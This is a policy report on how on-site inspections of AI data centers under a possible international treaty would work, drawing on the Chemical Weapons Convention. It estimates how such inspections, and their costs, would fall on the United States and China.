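# How inspections under an AI agreement would fall on the United States and China

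## Inspections under an AI agreement and the chemical weapons model

Verification is how the members of a treaty check that the others are keeping it. The most concrete proposal for verifying a treaty that limits advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is on-site inspection. Inspectors would enter the data centers where companies train and run AI models and compare what they find with what the host government has reported.

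No AI inspection treaty exists, and no international body inspects AI data centers. Everything written about how such inspections would work is proposal or analogy. The proposals come from a small, mostly recent technical literature. The analogies in it are repeatedly to older arms control bodies, including the one that inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997.

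### Why inspectors would look at chips

Developers train an AI model by running a program over very large amounts of data on many chips at once. "Compute" means those chips and the processing power they supply. AI development also needs data and algorithms, but both are information that anyone can copy onto a drive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges compute the easiest of the three inputs to control because it is physical. The paper adds that specialised AI chips far outperform other hardware, so a cheater could not easily fall back on ordinary computers.

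Scale also helps inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) focuses on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. That many chips need a building, a large power supply and cooling equipment, all of which are hard to hide or move quickly.

A state can learn part of this without anyone's permission through national technical means, which are its own satellites and other intelligence tools. These can reveal the broad outline of a rival's building programme, including its power supply, but are much worse at showing what the chips are doing. From above, a hall of processors training a forbidden model may look just like one answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for checking rules about computation, and that the inspected state has to take part.

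There is some disagreement over whether inspectors should track buildings at all. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to find and that several scattered sites can increasingly work together as one, while the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch. Under their scheme, a verifier first locates each chip, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then keeps it under observation, which still happens mostly in data centers.

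### What an inspector would check at a data center

An agreement would presumably set a threshold, perhaps a number of chips, and oblige each government to report every facility above it. A reported facility is called a declared site. In the simplest inspection Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors count the chips at a declared site and install security cameras so that nobody can move the chips elsewhere unnoticed. They think governments could do this immediately, given access.

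Counting the chips shows that they are present, but most of the rules that governments might want concern what the chips do, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. For these rules, the proposals use "compute accounting". The operator keeps a registry of the jobs its chips have run, and the verifier tests whether the registry is accurate. The two then work out whether enough chip time is unexplained to have allowed a violation.

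Suppose the smallest forbidden training run needs 2 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that declared jobs used 7 million of them, 200,000 are unaccounted for. The site could not have carried out the forbidden run alone that month, but ten such sites could have done it together. A clean result at one site therefore proves little until inspectors have accounted for the others, which gives them a reason to want wide access in any country with many data centers.

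Testing the registry is the hard part. A verifier could re-run some of the declared jobs and see whether the results match, but the operator would have to hand over code and data, so the two sides would need a data center that both trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart say that would be difficult. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would keep fast links among themselves but have only a low-bandwidth link to the outside, which could carry a model's text answers but not the traffic that large-scale training generates. Inspectors could confirm this by inspecting and monitoring the cabling, without reading any code.

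Baker and colleagues would add network taps to intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters to record physical traces of the work, for comparison with what the operator declared. Tamper-proof enclosures would protect the equipment between visits. They would also rely on interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and the intelligence agencies of the states involved. They describe six "layers" of verification in all, the sixth being security features inside the chips, and each layer in its full form is meant to be able to establish compliance alone.

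Baker and colleagues also distinguish checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. On a routine visit, inspectors can test whether a declared job was what the operator claimed and can help show that a known data center has no unexplained hours. They cannot show that no other data center exists, which requires chip records, informants, intelligence or the right to visit undeclared sites.

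It is uncertain how much of this could work today. Baker and colleagues, whose RAND working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, concede that much of the technology is unbuilt or untested. They think methods that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that determined states could probably get around methods that rely on chips or instruments until research advances. Harack and colleagues judge that regulation of data center computations cannot be verified now but could be after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an early agreement because they think physical access can often replace missing technology.

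If instruments can replace some visits, an agreement signed before they are ready would rely more heavily on visits, and the extra visits would fall on the countries with the data centers. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state might spread a banned training run over clusters of around 5,000 chips, so verifiers may have to watch fairly small sites. Harack and colleagues include the same risk in their assumptions. Lowering the size threshold for declaring sites would give inspectors more sites to visit.

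### How a chemical inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Many chemicals with military uses also go into ordinary products, so the convention allows a very large legitimate industry, and the OPCW has to check commercial plants that have no connection with weapons. The treaty sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists those with the least legitimate use, including nerve agents, while Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The treaty also covers a broad class of ordinary plants outside the schedules, called "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs).

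The process begins with a declaration. Article VI of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires each member to report its relevant chemicals and facilities within 30 days of joining and every year after that. The list of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) includes sites that made more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in the previous year. It gives the operator, exact location, main activities and approximate number of plants. Output is reported only in wide bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so the company doesn't have to reveal its exact production.

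The OPCW's staff choose which declared OCPFs to inspect by a weighted random method, within a cap on how many inspections one country can receive in a year. The notice goes to the government first. In India, the National Authority CWC, which deals with the OPCW on the country's behalf, acknowledges the notice within an hour and then tells the plant. A Schedule 1 facility gets at least 24 hours' warning and a Schedule 2 site at least 48. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs get at least 120 hours, and the visit may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, as Singapore Customs also explains to companies there.

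The treaty's verification annex, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the rules for the visit. Plant staff brief the team for up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the relevant plants and may interview employees, but only with a government representative present, who can object to a question as irrelevant. The host takes any photographs the inspectors request. At an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), they see records only if both sides agree that this would help. The inspectors have the fairly narrow aim of establishing that the site's activities match the declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. They can take samples to test for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

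The team gives the host government its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. It then writes a factual, confidential report within ten days, and the government can attach comments. If doubts remain, the OPCW's Director-General asks the government for clarification. If that fails, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, the 41-state body that handles questions of compliance.

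A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site under a regular programme, without any accusation of cheating. A member state can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a violation. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes challenge inspections as a complement to the routine system, because inspectors can go to any facility on the suspected state's territory, declared or not.

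Challenge inspections move much faster. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the request and the location before the team arrives in the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if a three-quarter majority decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No national of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the team. After the team arrives, the accused state can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours (four and a half days) while it disputes the boundary of the area and negotiates over access, but it must soon start recording the vehicles that leave.

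Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, the rules that let them check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists measures such as removing papers from offices, covering equipment and letting inspectors pick a sample of the buildings instead of seeing all of them. The host may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It must then show in some other way that what it has hidden does not violate the convention, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Managed access also applies to the OPCW's routine inspections of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

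### Why writers on AI look to it

Public figures usually name the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for AI inspections. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) traces the idea to scholars and to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and describes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as similar in structure to the IAEA. Under some proposals, inspectors would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

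The chemical convention is especially useful for comparison because it routinely sends international inspectors into private, dual-use industry, whose products serve both civilian and military ends, without requiring any suspicion of a violation. AI data centers are dual-use in much the same way, since the chips that could train a prohibited model also run search engines and office software. Their owners will want what chemical companies wanted, short visits that reveal nothing to competitors. Governments have learned to mediate between companies and inspectors. At American plants outside the defence and energy departments, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security leads the inspections, and its stated aim is to minimize disruption and protect business secrets while demonstrating compliance. The practice is also well established. By 2015 the OPCW had completed 3,000 inspections,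 according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015).

Some chemical inspection procedures would work less well for AI. Under managed access, a host may cover its computers and log them off. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, but in a data center the computers are what they came to inspect. Inspectors can also test a chemical sample for a banned substance without learning a company's recipe, while no equally simple test exists for a computation. The vehicle records that a host keeps before a challenge inspection would help inspectors detect a truck full of chips, but not deleted files. AI inspectors would also want cameras and meters running between visits. The CWC provides for permanent instruments like these at weapons facilities and Schedule 1 sites, but not at the ordinary plants that make the convention an attractive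 precedent. An AI agreement modelled on chemical industry inspections could therefore be much more intrusive than those inspections are.

Wasil's own reservation is about enforcement. The OPCW can suspend a member's privileges, as it did with Syria in 2021, but it depends on the United Nations Security Council for harsher measures, and Russia shielded Syria there. The United States and China also hold vetoes on the Council.

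The United States and China are the two countries that AI inspectors would visit most. Chemical sites are widely spread, and in 2015 over 80 of the CWC's 191 members had industrial facilities subject to inspection. Most AI compute is in the United States, with China a distant second. A treaty that sent inspectors to large data centers would therefore send the majority to the United States and many of the rest to China, its main rival, while most other members would host few visits or none. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in this concentration, since fewer governments have to agree before verification can work. But those few governments would be accepting nearly all of the visits, at sites that hold some of their most valuable commercial and military secrets, under rules that would seldom affect most other members.

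## How much AI compute is in the United States and China

The American and Chinese shares of the world's AI compute depend on how analysts count it. Some sort chips by the country where they are located, others by the nationality of the company that owns or uses them. Others count data centers, or add up the compute that went into the best-known models. For inspections, location matters most, because the government of the country where a data center stands has to let the inspectors in. If an American company owned a data center in Malaysia and rented it to a Chinese company, the inspectors would go to Malaysia.

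### Chips by location

The most recent estimate of AI compute by location dates from October 2026. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production, so the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself.

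On these figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Other countries together have roughly 18% of the total, nearly twice China's share.

Epoch AI usually measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. China's share is smaller in this unit than in number of chips, because many of its chips are weaker. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the Epoch AI data, China received 18% of the world's AI chips between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10% of the computing power. The American share of new compute, according to the same newsletter, was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

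Customs records are unreliable for smuggled chips because smugglers misreport shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. An analyst could count the same chips as being in Malaysia or in China, depending on which country's records they use. The 72% and 10% are also shares of everything delivered since 2022, which may include chips that no longer run.

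An older estimate, from Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work together), put about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. The American share is close to the one from customs data. The Chinese share is higher, perhaps partly because American purchases grew fast afterwards, but it is still about a fifth of the American share. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that uses Epoch AI's data treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they include only systems that someone could verify.

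### Chips by owner and by user

Counting by owner makes the gap wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five American "hyperscalers" (the companies with the largest data center businesses), together owned over 70%. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each designer had sold, then divided them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the hyperscalers' combined share was 63% in early 2024.

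By these figures, the United States owns about fourteen times as much compute as China, even without counting any other American owners. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly sixteen to one, much closer to this ownership ratio than to the seven-to-one ratio by location. The ownership ratio is higher than the location ratio partly because the ownership count excludes smuggled chips and includes only one Chinese chipmaker, Huawei.

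Ownership still matters for inspections, because an American company's secrets may be in a data center abroad. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has a large cluster in Norway. Norway would host the inspectors, but the confidential information would belong to CoreWeave and its customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, get almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud providers, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the compute that developers use separately from the compute they own. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of the well-known models in an Epoch AI database and finds almost none outside the United States and China. But Poleg assigns each model to the countries associated with it, and a developer in one country can train on chips in another. The totals are therefore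 good evidence of which countries have leading AI developers, but weaker evidence of where inspectors would travel.

### Why China's share is less certain

American companies publish accounts and building permits that analysts can compare with satellite images. For China, analysts have to work out the total from partial evidence. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, tries to do this by estimating four sources of supply separately. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, a figure ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI.

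| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2% |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 5% |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 5% |
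| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 14% |

Only the first three rows describe chips in China. They add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total. This is close to Epoch AI's customs-based figure of 10%, but the two estimates are not fully independent because ChinaTalk relies on Epoch AI for many of its chip counts.

Smuggling causes most of the uncertainty about how much compute is in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, higher than ChinaTalk's, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure blends two estimates. The first starts with indictments and press reports, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate supply chains, and scales that total up to allow for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the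 volume each seemed to handle. Epoch AI says it can't tell whether investigators have detected 10% of the diverted chips or 80%, and the total depends heavily on that share.

Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips gives an estimate of 1.7 to 3 million H100-equivalents in China, or roughly 8% to 15% of the world total. Even if smuggling were at the highest level Epoch AI considers plausible, the United States would still have nearly five times as much compute as China.

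Smuggled chips could complicate declarations as well as estimates. Selling them is legal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so a Chinese company that uses them may not have broken Chinese law. But the Chinese government might hesitate to declare a data center full of them, because inspectors who recorded serial numbers could help the US government find the suppliers.

The estimate for domestic chips is firmer because manufacturers report their shipments. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether the chips perform as well as advertised. Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate a chip's usefulness. China bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. They count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly, but ChinaTalk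 thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished model. It could therefore be reasonable to discount H20s in an agreement about training, but perhaps not in one that also covers running models.

Rented compute is the largest row in the table and the hardest to estimate. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ChinaTalk lowered its estimate of the rented share of China's compute from more than a third to about a fifth as of November 2026. That month, the United States began requiring a licence to supply chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. If Washington enforces the rule, the rented share should fall further. This compute adds to what Chinese developers can do, but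 inspectors would not go to China to check it.

### How large the sites are

The largest American sites are far larger than the known Chinese ones. One of the best-documented Chinese sites is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects a rise to 141,000 in early 2028, based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips that Huawei had available. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. A later Epoch AI estimate of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 would make Horinger about 5.5% of its size.

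The gap in electrical power is smaller than the gap in computing. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and Colossus 2 has 1,246, so the Chinese site has about 14% of the power. It gets less computing out of each megawatt because its chips are less efficient.

Counting sites by country is harder than measuring a single site. Epoch AI covers 99 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States. Texas has 15, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The sites outside the United States include two in Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya and DayOne Kempas. Nusajaya has 473 MW, and Epoch AI ranked it fifth in the world by power in a slightly earlier edition of the data.

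China had three of the 86 sites that Epoch AI covered in September 2026, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data. Globaia warns that this reflects what researchers can verify from public sources, not where companies are building. The list's history also tilts it towards the United States, since all 13 sites on it were American when Epoch AI published *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites held 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, so more than half was at sites the list did not cover.

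That gap is especially wide for China. Horinger and a smaller Alibaba site at Zhangbei together hold about 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of the country's 1.8 million by ChinaTalk's figures. Inspectors would have to rely on Beijing's declarations or on intelligence to locate the rest.

The United States has a smaller share of sites on broader lists. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a vendor's ranking based on Epoch AI's cluster data, counts 187 American clusters out of 746, or a quarter. It puts their capacity at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, about twice the world total at the end of 2025, so it must include planned clusters. Among data centers of every kind, most of which have little to do with AI, the American share is 45%, or 5,427 facilities, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Both figures suggest that an agreement covering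 a broad range of sites would include many outside the United States, though neither measures how many sites an agreement would cover.

An agreement would also have to define a site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, which as a rule of thumb means less than ten kilometres apart. A treaty could do the same, or it could count each building separately, which would multiply the number of declared sites in countries that build large campuses.

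### Whether two countries would host nearly all inspections

The size threshold for declaring a site would largely decide which countries receive inspectors, as the sites below show. The figures for these sites come from Epoch AI, some through the data file that Globaia (2026) published in September.

| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
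| Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 170 |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | 51,000 | 42 |
| Southgate Melbourne | Australia | 46,000 | 41 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 32,000 | 169 |
| xAI QTS Atlanta | United States | 11,000 | 17 |

A threshold of one million H100-equivalents would cover two known sites, Colossus 2 and Abilene, both in the United States. Lowering it to 750,000 would add at least three more, also American. China might have an undisclosed site of that size, but Horinger is far smaller. An agreement that covered only the largest data centers might therefore begin with inspections in the United States alone.

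A threshold of 60,000 H100-equivalents would cover Horinger and, given its power supply, almost certainly Nusajaya. A threshold of 30,000 would add Zhangbei and the sites in Norway and Australia. Scher and Thiergart are concerned about clusters of around 5,000 chips. A threshold low enough to cover those would bring in small sites such as the one in Atlanta, where SpaceXAI shares a building with other tenants.

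The unit in which an inspection threshold is set matters almost as much as the number. Zhangbei has about 213,000 chips, more than ten times as many as CoreWeave's Norwegian site, but less computing power. A threshold of 100,000 chips would include Zhangbei and exclude the Norwegian site, while a threshold of 40,000 H100-equivalents would do the opposite. A threshold of 400 MW would bring inspectors to Malaysia but not to Horinger or Zhangbei. American negotiators might favour counting chips or megawatts, which would raise China's share of the declared sites, while Chinese negotiators would have an interest in lowering that share.

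How many inspections each country received would also depend on how the inspectorate chose among sites. If it chose in proportion to compute, then based on the customs-based shares, 72 of every 100 inspections would take place in the United States, 10 in China and 18 elsewhere. The two countries would together receive 82, which is a large majority but not "nearly all", and the United States would receive about seven times as many as China.

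Visiting every declared site equally often would spread inspections more widely. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, in the same shares, and the average declared site has 200,000 in the United States and 50,000 elsewhere. The United States would then have 72 sites, China 40 and other countries 72. The United States and China would together host 61% of inspections, with fewer than two in the United States for every one in China, instead of seven. These site sizes are invented because nobody has a complete list, but American sites are probably larger on average. Third countries would therefore matter most in the low-threshold case, which also has the poorest data.

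### Planned growth in other countries

Several governments besides those of the United States and China want a larger share of AI compute. As of May 2025, Epoch AI listed a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, and very roughly estimated its capacity at 20 million H100-equivalents. That is about the combined computing power of all the leading AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. G42, an Emirati company, would build the campus and operate it with American partners. Epoch AI also listed a 3-gigawatt project in South Korea, a 1.5-gigawatt one in Saudi Arabia, and projects of about a gigawatt each in India and France. It rated these plans likely, but several had no confirmed chips, and developers often scale back or delay such plans.

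If the Abu Dhabi campus alone opened at its planned size, the United Arab Emirates would become a major destination for inspectors. Europe is further from becoming one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe now has about 5% of world compute and describes a scenario in which an ambitious building programme raises this to 15% by 2031. An agreement that capped inspections by country might also give governments a reason to encourage building elsewhere.

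So far, though, the United States' share of new compute has been rising, and it rose through the first half of 2026 even as other countries announced large projects. China's domestic industry seems unlikely to reverse this trend soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips use, Epoch AI estimates that its output in 2028 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Imports could increase China's compute more quickly, and Nvidia was preparing in 2026 to sell China its more advanced H200 chip. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

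If data centers grew everywhere, a fixed threshold would cover more sites each year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If data centers grew at the same rate, the counterpart of a site with 62,500 H100-equivalents today would have a million in three years. A threshold that now covers only two American sites could by then cover the counterparts of data centers that Malaysia and China already have.

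## What an inspection costs the inspected country

Inspections vary in how much they burden the host country. Some last a day and others a week. Some interrupt work at the site, and some reveal far more than the inspectors came to check. A count of the inspections the United States and China would host leaves out these differences.

"Inspection burden" can mean five things: the number of visits, the number of inspector-days (the number of inspectors multiplied by the days each spends on site), the disruption to the site's work, the money the host spends, or the secrets the host exposes.

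A country can rank first on one of these measures and near the bottom on another. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026) recounts this. Thirty people living at a site for a year make 10,950 inspector-days. The budget that the OPCW (2025) adopted pays for 210 industry inspections worldwide in 2026. Even if each took six inspectors and five days, which would be unusually long, they would total 6,300 inspector-days. Russia probably hosted more inspector-days in a year at one factory than all the members of the CWC now host at their chemical plants, yet Votkinsk would add little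 to a count of visits.

### What a chemical company has to provide

The UK government's guide for British companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, says a chemical weapons inspection team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if they are taking samples. An inspection can last up to 24 hours at an ordinary plant, which gets five days' notice, and up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site. Inspections of Schedule 1 facilities have no time limit. After an inspection, the team may stay another day to write up its findings. The treaty allows inspectors to work around the clock, but they try to keep to the site's normal hours.

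The company has to give the inspectors a lockable room with power and a telephone line, and the government asks the company to provide lunch. The company must also have staff on hand who can explain each plant. Inspectors typically ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment, and sometimes the first aid room and fire station. They check the declaration against production records, invoices and delivery notes, going back one calendar year at an ordinary plant and three at a Schedule 2 site. If they want to analyze samples, they need about 20 square metres of laboratory space.

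Inspections also take up the host government's staff time. Britain receives around ten a year and usually sends two officials and a technical adviser from its defence laboratory at Porton Down, an escort about as large as the inspection team.

Estimates of the cost to companies are old and vary widely. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, reports that the company in the first American trial inspection spent 100 staff hours and $10,000 preparing for it. The Defense Department expected costs of $200,000 to $500,000 at large, complex sites with secret defence work, where staff would have to train escorts, cover equipment and rehearse the visit. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that these figures were too high, partly because companies would get better at hosting inspections. Its own forecasts may also have overstated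 the burden, because it expected teams of six to ten inspectors, well above the British figure.

Inspecting a data center would require much the same rooms, records and escorts, but disruption could cost far more. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and an hour of computing on each is worth $2. If inspectors had to stop all the chips for a day to install or check equipment, the operator would lose $4.8 million, nearly ten times the Defense Department's highest estimate. Inspectors could count chips without stopping them, and operators would presumably insist on this. Some checks would still use computing time. If inspectors re-ran 1% of a site's declared work on the site's own chips, the operator would lose roughly 1% of its capacity.

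### Who pays for the inspectors

The OPCW pays for its industry inspections mainly out of all its members' annual dues, so a country doesn't pay more for having more of its chemical plants inspected. Members repay the OPCW only for checks on chemical weapons and on the facilities that made them. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) reports that the American bill for these checks fell from €3.5 million in the 2018 fiscal year to €352,000 in the next. For 2026, the OPCW expects only about €248,000 in repayments from all members together.

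The Office of Technology Assessment expected American companies to pay for their own preparations for inspections, since the government had set up no fund to reimburse them.

The number of inspections a country hosts can be far out of proportion to the dues it pays. India hosted 22 industry inspections in 2023, more than twice the British average, according to a chart from the National Authority CWC. But India pays 1.1% of the OPCW's dues for 2026 and the United Kingdom pays 4.0%, according to the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025). The OPCW uses the United Nations' scale, adjusted slightly for differences in membership.

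Under an AI agreement, the mismatch would be greatest for the United States. The table compares each country's dues with Epoch AI's estimate of the share of AI compute located there.

| | Share of AI compute | Share of OPCW dues, 2026 | OPCW dues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 22.0% | €17.6 million |
| China | 10% | 20.2% | €16.2 million |
| All other members | 18% | 57.8% | €46.2 million |

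If an AI inspectorate used this scale, China would pay almost as much as the United States. But if inspectors chose sites in proportion to compute, they would visit the United States seven times as often as China. Other countries would together pay more than half the cost, even though most inspections would take place in the United States and China.

Suppose AI inspections cost €33.2 million a year, the amount the OPCW budgeted for all its verification work in 2026. Under the OPCW's scale of dues, the United States would pay €7.3 million and China €6.7 million. If host countries paid instead, in proportion to their compute, the American bill would rise to €23.9 million and the Chinese bill would fall to €3.3 million. The United States would therefore have a financial reason to prefer ordinary dues, while China would have one to prefer charging hosts.

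An AI inspectorate would probably cost more per inspector than the OPCW does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But the cost would still be small compared with the value of the data centers.

Countries can still argue over small sums. In October 2025, the Chinese delegation to the OPCW described China as the second-largest payer of dues and said it still had concerns about the number of industry inspections, without saying whether it wanted more or fewer. It supported the budget anyway. When the OPCW adopted that budget, 32 members were behind on their dues, so an inspectorate that depends on dues can't count on receiving all of them on time.

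### Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

Chemical companies worried most about losing trade secrets. Inspection teams would include people from rival countries, some of whom might be tempted to look for secrets as well as violations. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that companies could manage the risk by preparing carefully, and that inspections might add only a little to it because industrial spies had many other methods.

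*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection must reveal enough to show that the host isn't cheating, but the same access may reveal military weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit in a war or an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. The level of monitoring is the probability that the monitoring state detects secret arming in a given period. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

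- Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. This sets a minimum level, which rises if the host could arm quickly or would gain a great deal from doing so.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. This sets a maximum level.

An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the maximum the host can safely accept. Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of detecting a cheater. If inspections reveal little beyond whether the host is complying, the host might safely accept monitoring that gives an 80% chance, and the two sides can settle anywhere between 60% and 80%. If inspections also reveal a lot of other information, the safe maximum might be 40%, and no level of monitoring would satisfy both sides.

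In the model, distrust alone would not prevent a deal. If inspections revealed only whether the host was cheating, the host could accept near-perfect monitoring without making itself weaker, so the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because, Coe and Vaynman argue, Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were. An AI inspectorate should therefore be careful about treating a refusal as proof of cheating, since a complying government may also have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

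The trade-off is worst where the restricted activity shares a site with other secrets, as it could at many data centers. The site described earlier has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and a forbidden training run needs at least 2 million. Suppose a chatbot company uses half of the chips, university scientists use a fifth, and a defence ministry uses the remaining 30%. The company and the scientists might let inspectors check their work under strict confidentiality rules. If the ministry refuses, 2.16 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is enough for a forbidden run.

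The host could hardly solve this by hiding the sensitive parts of the site from inspectors, as a chemical plant might, because the hidden part would be large enough to contain the violation. It could move the ministry's work to a separate building, so that inspections of the commercial site exposed fewer secrets. But inspectors would then want to know what the chips in the new building were doing. If the agreement exempted military buildings, a government could hide a forbidden run in one.

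Even the commercial part of a site could reveal useful military information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what inspectors might ask for: the number of chips, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, the traffic between them and details of the training. Daley argues that a rival could use this to learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. The rival could also learn how a leading AI company organizes its most valuable process.

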